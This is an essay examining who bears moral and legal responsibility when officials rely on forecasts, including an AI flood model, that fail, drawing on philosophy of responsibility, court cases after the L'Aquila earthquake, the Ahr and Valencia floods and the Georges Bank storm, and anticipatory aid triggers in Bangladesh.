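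Whether it matters that there is so little blame to assign depends on why we wanted more. If the aim is to prevent another flood from killing people, correcting the three small faults matters more than finding someone to blame severely. The families may also want someone to acknowledge that their relatives' deaths were a wrong, and three minor reprimands will not give them that. But if nobody did anything seriously wrong, it would be dishonest to tell them that someone did.

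### Holding the council or the company responsible

Perhaps the town or the vendor is to blame as an organisation. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with organisations, which can pursue goals and reach decisions that no single member made. He argues that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about it and controls what it does. A flood-forecasting company with managers, procedures and a complaints department probably meets these conditions. List also thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is built to behave morally or someone agrees in advance to accept liability.

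*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that such an agreement fills a gap in responsibility only if there are independent reasons to hold the group responsible. A vendor's promise to pay for every missed flood would help the families, but it wouldn't make the vendor guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the further worry that blaming groups is unjust to members who did not cause the harm. This can happen in a town where the council pays compensation out of local taxes, because survivors then fund part of their own compensation.

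Group responsibility is often the better description, because a council can keep its promises, change its procedures and apologise for a decision even after the councillors and engineers involved have left. What individuals did still needs to be examined, because fining a company does not punish a manager who hid a report and has since moved to a competitor.

### Answering for harm without fault

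People can also owe something for a harm they are not to blame for. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort him, but we would think badly of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Tony Honoré went further and argued that people who take credit when their decisions turn out well must also answer for the ones that turn out badly. The mayor benefited from the 99 nights when she kept everyone at home and nothing happened, because the town was undisturbed and she perhaps gained some votes. On Honoré's view, she must also answer for the hundredth night, when the same decision turned out badly.

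Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people are responsible for the harm. He means responsibility as answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. The mayor can explain why she relied on the figure, and the vendor can explain how it tested the model. These explanations give the families more than a search for one guilty person would, and the obligation applies even if everyone behaved well.

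The main difficulty with answerability is that it can be unfair to people with little control. Honoré's bargain suits somebody who makes many decisions and gains from most of them, but a mayor may face one serious flood in her life and lose her career over it. Answerability can also be too easy on everyone else. If everyone involved explains themselves and apologises, it may be hard to tell the person who lied from those who did nothing wrong. Answerability therefore works best alongside an inquiry into fault and should not replace one.

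Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices, such as whether to move a care home at a 30% chance of flooding, will probably hurt people either way, and leaving such choices to a machine could spare an official from making them. But somebody would still have to set the machine's threshold, and that person would be making the same choice for every future flood, probably without meeting any of the residents.

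### Many hands

Much of the apparent gap in responsibility is older than computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Thompson rejects both putting responsibility on whoever is at the top and spreading it over the whole organisation. He prefers to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and whether she acted willingly, and then to examine her excuses, such as that the harm would have happened without her or that she did not know.

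Judging each person's responsibility separately can produce odd results, however. Suppose the town's five councillors vote unanimously to remove its river gauges. If any one of them had voted no, the gauges would still have been removed, by four votes to one. So if people are responsible only for what they alone could have prevented, none of the councillors is responsible for a decision they all made. A better test is whether each took part knowing what the vote was for, which makes all five responsible.

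Giving one person the whole decision would avoid the puzzle, but it has a drawback. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about one type of group decision. If the procedure never leaves a responsibility gap, and never makes different people responsible for different features of the outcome, then a single person must be deciding everything. Japanese law comes close to this for evacuation orders, which are up to the head of the municipality. The public then knows whom to blame, but a mistake can still come from the gauges, the model or the weather forecast, which the head of the municipality does not control.

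### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to a highly automated system may take the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators. They had made mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading panel. A mayor who sees "1%" on a screen, with no sign that half the gauges are offline,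 is in much the same situation.

Elish also criticises the usual reassurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. A vendor that says "the commander approves every order" describes a safeguard but also names the person who will take the blame. People may feel this mismatch between blame and control, since Faas and colleagues found that drone overseers with one available button felt less responsible for a crash.

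An official can also use this idea as an excuse, because she may have had little control over the model and still have had real control over the evacuation. She is a crumple zone only if she could not reasonably have done better with the information, time and authority she had. The story so far does not include enough detail to tell whether this is true of the mayor.

### The mayor's case, four ways

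The table lists a verdict for each of four versions of the flood. In all of them, the model's estimate was 1%, the mayor evacuated nobody, and 100 people died.

| What investigators find | Mayor | Council | Forecaster | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was sound, and the town was unlucky | No blame, but must explain her decision | No blame, but should support survivors | No blame, if the model's record was good | No blame |
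| The vendor hid a known flaw | No blame, unless she had reason to doubt the model | Some, if it bought the model without an independent test | Some, if its own records would have shown the flaw | Most of the blame |
| The council had cut the river gauges | Some, if she knew the reading lacked them | Most, if it understood the danger | Some, if it passed on the reading without saying so | Some, if the software hid the missing data |
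| The mayor ignored callers reporting rising water | Most of the blame | Some, if it never trained her or staffed the phones | None, if it never heard of the calls | None, unless it had told users to trust only the model |

If the model was sound, the projection was not wrong, since 1% events do happen. Over a hundred such nights, staying would lead to about 100 deaths and evacuating every time to about 220. The mayor's policy was therefore better, although an evacuation that night would have saved 78 people. Philosophers disagree about whether the deaths can make her more blameworthy than a mayor who made the same choice on a dry night. Thomas Nagel observed that we judge people partly by how things turn out, even though most of us think we should judge them only for what they control. That is the better standard for public officials, because punishing mayors for bad luck would teach them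 to evacuate on every 1% night, and more people would die.

After the flood, nobody knows that the model was sound, and the flood itself is evidence against it. Suppose the model gave a 1% chance of flooding, and investigators were 90% sure beforehand that such a forecast was accurate but thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was 20%. The probability of a sound model and a flood was then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and the probability of a faulty model and a flood was 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Given that the flood happened, the chance that the model is faulty is 2/2.9, or about 69%. Investigators therefore have good reason to examine the vendor, but they shouldn't blame the mayor for lacking evidence that didn't exist before the flood.

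In the version with the hidden flaw, suppose the vendor knew that its model gave 1% on some nights when the true chance was 20%. At 20%, expected deaths would have been 6 with an evacuation and 20 without one, so the mayor would have ordered an evacuation had she known the true chance. This case matches Matthias's example of the exploding candle. Sparrow argues conversely that if a manufacturer openly admits a limitation, the people who use the machine anyway take on the risk. The vendor therefore remains responsible unless it discloses the flaw, in which case responsibility moves to the buyer. This holds even if the model is a neural network that nobody can fully explain, because the vendor knew that the figure was too low on those nights, whether or not it knew why.

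The theories differ over who at the vendor is to blame. Suppose an engineer reported the flaw, a manager postponed the correction until after a sale, and the sales staff knew nothing. Thompson's method puts the blame on the manager. List's allows us to blame the company as well, for having procedures that let one manager set aside a safety report. These verdicts are compatible, and the families need both, because dismissing the manager would not fix the procedures. The manager probably also meets Danaher's standard for punishment, having known that people could die and accepted that risk on their behalf.

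In the version with the missing gauges, if the council cut them to keep an ambulance running and its engineers said the model would still be reliable, it may have made a reasonable choice that went wrong. If the engineers warned that the model would become unreliable in exactly the storms that flood the town, the councillors are to blame for ignoring them. To blame the councillors for the deaths as well, investigators would have to show that readings from the missing gauges would have raised the forecast early enough to prevent those deaths. Some philosophers would blame the councillors equally whether or not a flood ever came, because they took the same risk with people's lives. Others think the deaths add to their guilt.

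The calls change the case most. If they reached only a switchboard that never passed them on, the mayor did not ignore them, and the fault lies with whoever arranged the phones, as with the paramedics' lost report in Altadena. But suppose she heard about them and went back to sleep because the model put the chance of a flood at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The town's threshold was 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39, so the calls justified an evacuation if they were only about two and a half times as likely on a flood night as on a dry one. Evacuating after the calls might have prevented only 40% of the deaths, in which case the threshold would have been 5% and the calls would have needed to be about five times as likely. Several people separately reporting water in the street would easily meet that standard, unless the model had already taken the same rise in water into account.

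The mayor might reply that experiments on automation bias show most people trust a screen too much. That would explain her mistake without fully excusing it, since she could have sent someone to look at the river. But if nearly everyone in her position would have done the same, she is less blameworthy than somebody who took an unusual risk, and the council that gave her the software without training deserves more of the blame. On Danaher's account, a mayor who misjudged three confused calls was careless and does not deserve punishment for it, whereas one who understood what the callers were saying and could not be bothered to act was reckless.

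### Does following the machine excuse an official?

An official can defend a decision by saying "I followed the model" only if the model had a good record on this kind of flood, nobody had found reason to doubt it that night, and the decision made sense at the probability it gave. If so, her decision was justified and she does not need an excuse. If she followed the model just because it was on the screen, she has no such defence, even if the model was right.

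People seem to give decision-makers little credit for following a machine's advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to judge decision-makers who had followed or rejected written advice from a human or an AI. When someone behaved selfishly on advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (37.8 against 35.7), but they did not punish the decision-maker any less for following the human. The difference in responsibility is tiny, and the study concerned selfishness rather than mistakes about danger, so it is weak evidence of how a flooded town would judge a mayor. If the same pattern held there, a mayor who relied on an AI would be held slightly more responsible than one who relied on a hydrologist with the same record. That would be hard to justify, since both mayors would have had equally good reasons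 for relying on the advice.

Officials may nevertheless expect that following an automated projection will protect them from criticism, as Hida City's chart probably protects a mayor who issues an order at Level 4. This protection is useful if it lets her act early without fear, but harmful if it leads her to keep relying on a 1% reading at midnight while her neighbours are calling to tell her about the water.

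### Judging an override

An official who overrides the model should be held to the same standard as one who follows it, which is whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence she had or should have had. The outcome is poor evidence of that. If the model projects a 1% chance of flooding and a mayor evacuates because the hospital's cellar is filling with water, she has judged well even if the town stays dry. If she evacuates because of a dream and saves 78 people, she was lucky, and she should not be allowed to make the decision that way again.

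The same standard can require different amounts of evidence. In the invented town, a mayor who wants to evacuate despite a calibrated reading of 1% needs evidence about two and a half times as likely before a flood as on a dry night. To keep people at home despite a reading of 10%, she needs evidence more than four times as likely on a dry night as before a flood, because 10% is further above the threshold of 2.5% than 1% is below it. At a reading of 50%, that evidence would have to be 39 times as likely. So the better the model's record and the further its figure is from the threshold, the more evidence an official needs to depart from it. If she knows the model has no record on floods like this one, its figure counts for less, and so does her departure from it.

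Following a model's projection is a choice, just as overriding it is, and it is easier to do without thinking. Some people would still hold overriding to a stricter standard, because an official who uses her own judgement instead of a tested model has chosen to take the risk herself. They have a point, since personal judgement is often worse than a good model and an official can use it to favour her friends' neighbourhood. But if reviewers ask only the officials who overrode the model for their reasons, they will miss the mayor who slept through the calls. They should ask her too, including after nights when no flood came, because nobody is looking for someone to blame then.

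## How have courts treated officials and experts after failed warnings?

Neighbours could ask whether the invented mayor's decision was reasonable, but a court asks narrower questions, such as whether a particular person broke a particular law and whether that caused a particular death. Italian, German, Spanish and American courts and prosecutors asked different versions of these questions after the disasters below. None of the cases involved AI, and only one official's conviction has survived every appeal.

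### L'Aquila: a conviction for reassurance

In January 2009, small earthquakes began shaking the central Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local man who was not a scientist began publishing his own predictions (EPS News, *The L'Aquila sentences*, 2015). On 31 March, a government panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met there. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department, had described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public, according to a wiretap that Rosen (2014) describes. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview just before the meeting that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy.

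The claim that a few months of small tremors had significantly relieved the fault was wrong, because a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as about a thousand of magnitude 4.3. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

Prosecutors persuaded the trial judge that the experts had offered "disastrous reassurance" when they should have told people the risk was real, according to *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014). The prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Relatives said the reassurance had led people to stay in homes they would otherwise have left. In October 2012 the judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years.

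In November 2014 three appeal judges cleared the six scientists, whose lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The judges upheld part of De Bernardinis's conviction and cut his sentence to two years. The Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' and families' appeals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from INGV, Italy's geophysics institute. *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

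The final result distinguishes the people who assessed the risk from De Bernardinis, who told the public there was none. That seems broadly right, though it is lenient toward the other six in one respect, since they could have publicly corrected him during the six days that followed. A mayor who tells residents that a model gives a 1% chance of flooding is in the experts' position, but if she sees the same projection and tells them they are safe, she is closer to De Bernardinis.

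It can also be easier to connect a death to officials' reassurance than to their silence. A widower can testify that his wife always slept outside after a tremor but stayed in on the night she died because of what she had heard on television. If officials say nothing, the family has to guess what she would have done with a warning.

### The Ahr valley: breaches of duty that proved no deaths

The flood of 14 and 15 July 2021 killed 135 people in Germany's Ahr valley. The district of Ahrweiler had received weather warnings since 12 July. On the afternoon of the 14th the state environment agency, using a conventional river model, forecast a level of just over five metres at Altenahr, where the record was about 3.7 metres. In the early evening it lowered the forecast to about four metres and later raised it to nearly seven. These figures come from evidence given to the state parliament's inquiry.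 The flood destroyed the gauge that night, and later estimates put the peak at around ten metres.

Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz* (2024) describes what the district did. At 14:34 the volunteer who headed its disaster response sent an alert through KATWARN, a warning app, telling people to avoid cellars and underground garages. The technical command had no duty roster, so who turned up when the pagers went off was a matter of chance. The command met at 17:40. A second alert at 19:35 extended the warning to ground-floor flats. The district's elected administrator, Jürgen Pföhler, was at the command post only from about 19:00 to 20:00.

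The command recognised the danger to the towns on the lower river at about 21:00. It raised the alarm to the highest level at about 22:04, and at 23:09 it recommended evacuating a 50-metre strip on each side of the river. In Sinzig, near the river's mouth, the flood wave reached a home for disabled people at about 2:00 and killed twelve residents.

Prosecutors investigated Pföhler and the head of the technical command for negligent homicide by omission. In August 2021, according to BRF, they suspected that residents should have been warned, and perhaps evacuated, from 20:30. They dropped the case in April 2024, although they had found serious failings. Both men had a legal duty to protect residents. Pföhler had set up no administrative staff and no adequate system for handling information, and should have seen that the organisation was deficient. He should also have been at the command post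 throughout.

The case failed because German law punishes an omission only if the missing act would have prevented the death "with a probability bordering on certainty", and lowering the risk is not enough. The prosecutors' expert said that nobody could model what an earlier warning or a better command would have achieved. Firefighters had warned many of the people who later died, and some refused to leave or went back for their belongings. The prosecutors also doubted that a mass evacuation could have worked by the time the command understood the danger, and thought it might have killed more people.

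Suppose that an evacuation call at 20:30 would have given each of the 135 victims an even chance of surviving. About 67 of them would then be expected to survive, and unless their fates all depended on the same thing, it is practically certain that at least one would have. But each victim's chance would still be only 50%, so under the German test the failure to make the call did not cause any of the deaths. This may be the right standard for a prison sentence, but it makes it very hard to hold anyone criminally responsible for a failure whose harm is spread over a whole valley.

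The prosecutors' reasoning about fault is more troubling. They argued that the command could not be blamed for its late and unclear warnings because it had no accurate picture of the flood, and that Pföhler could not have known more than the command did. Yet the missing information system was one of the failings they attributed mainly to him. They considered it separately and found that it, too, could not be shown to have caused a death. On this reasoning, an administrator benefits from preparing badly, because his ignorance on the night excuses him and the chaos makes the consequences impossible to prove.

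The prosecutors also held that no forecast justified evacuating the whole valley on the morning of 14 July, because none predicted a flash flood on that scale. That is fair for the morning, but by mid-afternoon the model projected a level well above the previous record, and even the lowered evening forecast exceeded that record. These forecasts were a good reason to doubt that this would be the ordinary storm operation the command had planned for, though not a reason to expect a level of ten metres.

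The families have since lost at every stage. The chief prosecutor's office rejected their complaint in October 2025. Its *Ahrtal FAQ* (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz) explains that there could be no trial just to examine the facts in public, because German prosecutors may not bring charges when they think an acquittal more likely than a conviction. Doing so knowingly can be a crime.

Ralph and Inka Orth, whose daughter Johanna died at 22, then asked the higher regional court in Koblenz to force a prosecution. The court refused in June 2026, mainly on formal grounds. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Warum wird es nach der Ahrtal-Flut keine Anklage geben?*, the judges found that the 4,208-page application did not give its own account of events, including the weather forecasts, river levels and warnings. The Orths' lawyer disputes this, saying the application followed the usual practice. The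 couple can still turn to the Federal Constitutional Court.

Pföhler may still face a disciplinary penalty. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut* reports that in December 2026 a state ministry asked a court to strip him of his pension for alleged breaches of duty during the flood. He already receives only two-thirds of it and denies the accusations. The administrative court in Trier had set no hearing date by 3 December, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht* (2026). A disciplinary court can consider whether he did his job without deciding whom he would have saved, so a disciplinary case fits the prosecutors' findings much better than a homicide charge.

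### Valencia: the alert at 20:11

On 29 October 2024 a *dana*, a slow-moving autumn storm, flooded the Spanish province of Valencia and killed at least 230 people. The state weather agency had forecast it clearly enough for the University of Valencia to suspend all its activities. RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes* (2026) reports testimony from the mayor of Benetússer, Eva Sanz, that her town hall received a red alert at 10:00. She also watched the regional president, Carlos Mazón, say at a press conference that the storm was moving towards the hills of Cuenca.

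The water that killed people in Benetússer came down the Poyo, a ravine that is usually dry. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana une a la causa comunicaciones* (2026) quotes radio recordings in which local police further upstream reported at 12:02 that the ravine was full from bank to bank. At 17:10 people were calling the emergency number for help. In the same hour the emergency centre was phoning towns on a different river to warn them that the Forata dam was about to release up to 1,000 cubic metres of water a second, but many of those calls did not get through. At about 18:30 one staff member told the mayor of Benimodo that no other mayor had been reached before him, according to Europa Press' *Concejal de Alginet al CEE el 29O ante la convocatoria*.

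At 16:13 the river agency emailed that the flow in the Poyo ravine was falling. According to press accounts, its next email about the ravine came at about 18:43, when the flow had reached nearly 1,700 cubic metres a second. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, argues that the government therefore lacked the information it needed to warn people. The agency replies that its gauge readings were available online throughout. These were measurements, not projections, but treating a lack of emails as a sign of safety is the same mistake officials make when a model raises no alarm. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, found that the agency had concealed nothing and called the officials' complaints about missing information absurd, according to Ara's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"*.

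Even with the data, some towns would have been badly prepared. Benetússer's emergency plan covered floods from the river Turia but not from the Poyo, much as Higashine's criteria were based on the Mogami and left out the Shiromizu.

The judge says the alert, which goes to every phone in an area, could have gone out at 17:20, Diari València reports in *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. It went out at 20:11, when Benetússer, where it was not raining, already had a metre and a half of water in the streets. Eleven people died there, most of them in garages. The message advised people to avoid travelling. The judge has called it late, and wrong in content because many victims died at home or in garages, according to La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025).

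Two people, Pradas and her deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso, are under investigation for reckless homicide and injury. Although Mazón spent about four hours that day in a restaurant, the region's high court refused to investigate him in March 2026 and confirmed this in April, because emergency law gave the president no specific duty to act. According to El Periódico's *El TSJCV archiva la causa de la dana para Mazón* (2026), he would have taken command only if the emergency had been raised to its highest level. Courts should not invent duties after a disaster, but this rule makes a president safer from prosecution if he never takes charge. The regional parliament could change the rule.

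In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were "clear indications" that the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, could have been avoided. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that she also ordered new evidence. In early December she was still hearing mayors and adding recordings to the file, and nobody had gone on trial.

If Pradas and Argüeso are tried, causation will probably be the hardest point to prove, as it was in Germany. An early alert telling people to stay out of garages would very plausibly have saved lives, but it is harder to show that it would have saved a particular person, and Spanish courts, like German ones, have often demanded near certainty for deaths by omission. The Ahr district sent the same advice through an app at 14:34, hours before the worst of the flood, and many of its dead were still found in cellars and garages.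 The Spanish alert would probably have done better because it reaches far more people than an app does.

### Brown v. United States: the broken buoy

In November 1980, two lobster boats from Massachusetts went to Georges Bank, an Atlantic fishing ground, on a forecast that did not predict the storm that hit them. Several of the crew died. A government weather buoy on the bank had a faulty wind sensor, and the families sued.

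The trial judge found the government liable in 1984 and awarded $1.25 million. He reasoned that because the government had encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts, it had to prepare those forecasts with care, which included keeping the buoy in repair. A similar argument had succeeded in the Supreme Court in 1955, after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse lamp go out and a barge ran aground.

In 1986 the federal appeal court in Boston reversed the decision. The law that lets people sue the United States for negligence exempts "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgement. The court considered how many buoys to maintain, and how quickly to mend them, to be such a choice because it was about how to spend limited money. The judges also distinguished forecasts from lighthouses, because a sailor can count on a lighthouse to be lit but everyone knows that forecasts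 are sometimes wrong.

This argument is persuasive about repairs but less so about disclosure. Telling fishermen that the sensor was out would have taken almost no money or effort, and they could have decided for themselves how far to trust a forecast made without it.

The ruling probably protects the American government when it chooses one automated forecasting model over another, leaves a river without a gauge or keeps using software with a known weakness. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that officials have no discretion for the law to protect when a rule tells them exactly what to do. If a weather agency's own manual required staff to withdraw a model whenever a key sensor failed, and they left it running, the families would have a much better case, which gives an agency that fears lawsuits a reason to write vague manuals.

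It is less clear how courts would treat a case in which software sent an alert, or failed to, without a human decision that night. A family could argue that nobody made a policy judgement. The government would answer that it exercised its judgement when it set the alert threshold, and a court might well agree. A private vendor does not have the government's immunity, although courts sometimes extend that protection to contractors who followed the government's specifications. A contract may also cap what the vendor owes.

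### What each system punishes

| Case | What the law asked | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila | Did false reassurance lead particular people to stay in danger? | One conviction, six acquittals |
| Ahr valley | Would the missing act almost certainly have saved a particular person? | No charges, disciplinary claim pending |
| Valencia | Did those legally in command recklessly fail to warn? | Two people under investigation |
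| Georges Bank | Was the government's failure a policy choice? | No compensation |

The European Court of Human Rights applies a different test because it judges states rather than individuals. It held Russia responsible for the deaths at Tyrnauz. In other right-to-life cases, it has said that a state is responsible if it neglected reasonable measures that had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome. Failing to order an evacuation that had an even chance of saving each victim would meet that test, but not the German one. If the Orths lose in the Constitutional Court, they could take their case to the European Court.

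Compensation also depends on who is prosecuted. In Spain, a victim who claims damages from an official in a criminal case must also claim against the administration, so that it pays if the official cannot, according to TodoAlicante's *Judge rejects Generalitat involvement* (2025). If the criminal case fails, however, victims have to bring a new claim elsewhere.

### Does the fear of court change what officials say?

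After the L'Aquila convictions, scientists warned that experts would stop advising governments. The president of the Major Risks Commission and several colleagues resigned the next day. Three months later, after a moderate earthquake in Tuscany, the authorities passed on a warning of possible further shocks, and thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors. No large earthquake came that night. The resignations and the Tuscan warning fit the prediction that liability leads to silence or over-warning. But the Tuscan officials might have issued the warning even without the trial, because they had seen at L'Aquila the harm that reassurance can do.

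Medicine offers better evidence of how liability affects decisions. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that limits on malpractice liability in American states reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors seem to practise defensively. It is less certain that mayors would, since a doctor sees thousands of patients and learns quickly what gets colleagues sued.

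Under the cost-loss rule, liability could distort a mayor's decision. A mayor who thinks only of herself might regard a conviction after a missed flood as 1,000 times worse than the complaints after a needless evacuation. If she were certain to be convicted, she would evacuate at any chance of flooding above 0.1%, although the invented town's threshold is 2.5%. At a 1% forecast she would order people out, and 2.2 people would be expected to die instead of 1. If convictions were so hard to obtain that only one missed flood in a hundred led to one, her threshold would rise to 10%. At a 5% forecast she would then keep people at home, and 5 would be expected to die instead of 3. Real mayors care about their residents, so the effect would be smaller, but either too much or too little liability can lead to more deaths.

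What the law punishes matters as much as how severely. If it punishes false reassurance, experts are safest saying nothing, and if it punishes failure to warn, officials are safest warning about everything. Neither rule should threaten a forecaster who gives an honest probability and says what the model leaves out, and the final L'Aquila judgment gives her some protection. But that judgment came three years after the convictions, and the six experts had spent two of those years under a six-year sentence. KQED reports that one of them, Giulio Selvaggi, told *Nature* after his acquittal that there was "nothing to celebrate". It also cites the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr., who thinks the precedents that protect American weather forecasters would protect other scientific forecasters too.

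Immunity can prevent courts from establishing why people died, a drawback its defenders tend to understate. The appeal court in Brown never had to decide whether a working buoy would have kept the boats in harbour, so the families lost both the damages and the finding about why their relatives died. Civil or disciplinary proceedings, or an inquiry like the ones after the Eaton Fire, can examine a forecast without sending a forecaster to prison. The Koblenz chief prosecutor's office similarly notes that the state parliament had already examined the Ahr flood in public, and asks whether it would be humane to try people whose acquittal is foreseeable.

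The parliament could not rule on anyone's rights. If the Trier court hears the case against Pföhler, a dispute between him and the state about his pension, its judges will have to decide more than five years after the flood what his duties to the district were that night.

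## May an aid agency let a forecast trigger its action?

In 2021 Luxembourg's officials had a worrying forecast but no agreed response. Some aid agencies now agree on their response beforehand, an approach they call anticipatory action. Shahjahan (2025), in *The effectiveness of anticipatory humanitarian action for cyclone response in Bangladesh*, lists its four parts as a forecast, a trigger, planned actions and money set aside to pay for them. He coordinates this work at the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society. The Red Cross writes the four parts into a document called an early action protocol. When a forecast reaches the trigger, staff can spend the money at once, without appealing to donors or debating again whether to act.

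The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has let forecasts trigger aid since 2015 and says it reached 4.1 million people in 36 countries this way in 2023. The forecasts come mainly from conventional weather and river models, not AI.

### A cyclone protocol in Bangladesh

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approved the current cyclone protocol for Bangladesh in January 2024. The protocol covers 14 coastal districts for five years. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) gives the conditions for each of the protocol's two stages.

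| | Getting ready | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the storm | At least 72 hours | At least 30 hours |
| Forecast wind on the coast | 125 km/h or more | 125 km/h or more |
| Expected damage | A quarter of household assets in a union, the smallest unit of local government | The same |
| Whose forecast counts | At least two of five named sources | Bangladesh's or India's weather service |

The protocol also mentions official storm signals, but they are redundant because staff may act on the forecast wind and damage with or without one. In 2023 the signal was still required, according to Bangladesh Red Crescent Society's *Collective Efforts for Preparedness and Anticipatory Action Pay Off* (2024). Under the new wording, the Red Crescent can act on an Indian forecast while Bangladesh's weather service is still deciding whether to raise its signal.

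Once the protocol takes effect, volunteers warn about 150,000 people. They hire two vehicles or boats for each of 250 shelters, and each makes four trips. They plan to carry 40,000 people, or 20 per trip, along with some of their livestock and belongings. At the shelters, 50,000 people receive drinking water and either flattened rice and sugar or energy biscuits. IFRC calls the food an incentive to evacuate. According to Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based financing in Bangladesh*, lighting the shelters at night and moving people's animals also encourage people to evacuate.

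The government still decides whether to order an evacuation. The forecast determines when the trucks and food arrive, which nobody has to accept. This makes the protocol much easier to defend than a rule that automatically ordered people to leave.

The budget is about 500,000 Swiss francs, of which 201,172 is for the actions, or about 1.34 francs for each person warned. The rest pays for training and equipment, which the Red Crescent needs whether or not a cyclone comes. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the Red Crescent had spent 191,858 francs by the end of 2025 without activating the protocol. That is nearly as much as the actions would cost, although the rescue kits and first-aid training are useful in any storm.

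### When cyclones came

The protocol has been activated once, under an earlier version, for Cyclone Amphan in 2020. On 18 May, two days before the storm struck the coast, a committee examined the weather data and judged that the storm had reached the threshold, so even this trigger left some room for human judgement. The Red Crescent supplied 36,500 people in 192 shelters, about 1.5% of the 2.4 million people who went to 12,078 shelters across the country. About 4,400 animals also reached safety.

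A later evaluation found that people in the supported shelters were more likely to have received water and sanitation supplies, had fewer problems there and reported better health just after the storm. Shahjahan adds that the evaluation found no clear effect on whether people kept their possessions. Because it compared people by the support they received, it shows that the supplies helped, but not that the trucks or food persuaded anyone to leave home who would otherwise have stayed.

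In May 2023 Cyclone Mocha approached with winds of up to 280 km/h, and some 700,000 people in Bangladesh evacuated. The forecasts did not meet the trigger's conditions 30 hours ahead, so the protocol released no money. The Red Crescent acted anyway, using other money from its partners. In the Rohingya refugee camps around Cox's Bazar, agencies followed a system of early alerts that did not depend on the trigger. Bangladesh reported no deaths, which the Red Crescent attributes to years of preparation, but the storm also changed course at the last moment and came ashore in Myanmar. More than 40,000 people in the camps still lost their shelters to the edge of the storm.

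The trigger was arguably correct not to activate for Mocha, since the worst of the storm went elsewhere. But nobody knew that 30 hours ahead, and the Red Crescent evidently thought the danger serious enough to act. It concluded that agencies can act early without a trigger, which is true if somebody has spare money, as the partners in Cox's Bazar did. A poorer branch facing a less prominent storm would have had only the protocol to rely on.

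Agencies with different triggers can respond differently to the same storm. The cyclone protocol stayed inactive throughout 2024, according to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol 2024 Annual Report* (2025). But before Cyclone Remal that year, a group of agencies working with RIMES, a regional early-warning organisation, declared with 48 hours' notice that its own trigger had been met, and paid households 5,000 taka (about $40) each.

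A trigger can also fire too late. In October 2022 the forecast for Nepal's Karnali river met WFP's trigger one day before the flood peaked, and the first payments went out two days after the peak. By then, most of the programme's recipients had already been through the worst of the flooding.

The opposite failure, releasing aid for a hazard that never comes, is harder to study. The main evaluations cover floods and cyclones that did strike, so they cannot show how much agencies spend on false alarms. Even when a flood comes as forecast, agencies probably pay some households that stay dry. In Nepal, satellite data showed flooding on only about a quarter of the farmland in the area surveyed.

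### Should an agency bind itself?

The strongest reason for an agency to commit in advance to acting on a forecast is speed. After Bangladesh's 2019 floods, cash from the UN's emergency fund reached people about 100 days after the peak. In 2020, with a trigger in place, WFP sent the first payments three days before the forecast peak. According to the Center for Global Development, agreeing on funding beforehand avoids the delay of raising money once people are visibly in need. An agency with 30 hours' notice of a cyclone could do almost nothing if it had to ask donors first.

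Committing to a rule early also makes favouritism harder. People who write a rule in January do not know whose district a storm will hit in May, so they have less chance to help their friends. A minister who later wants trucks sent to a marginal constituency has to argue against a published number.

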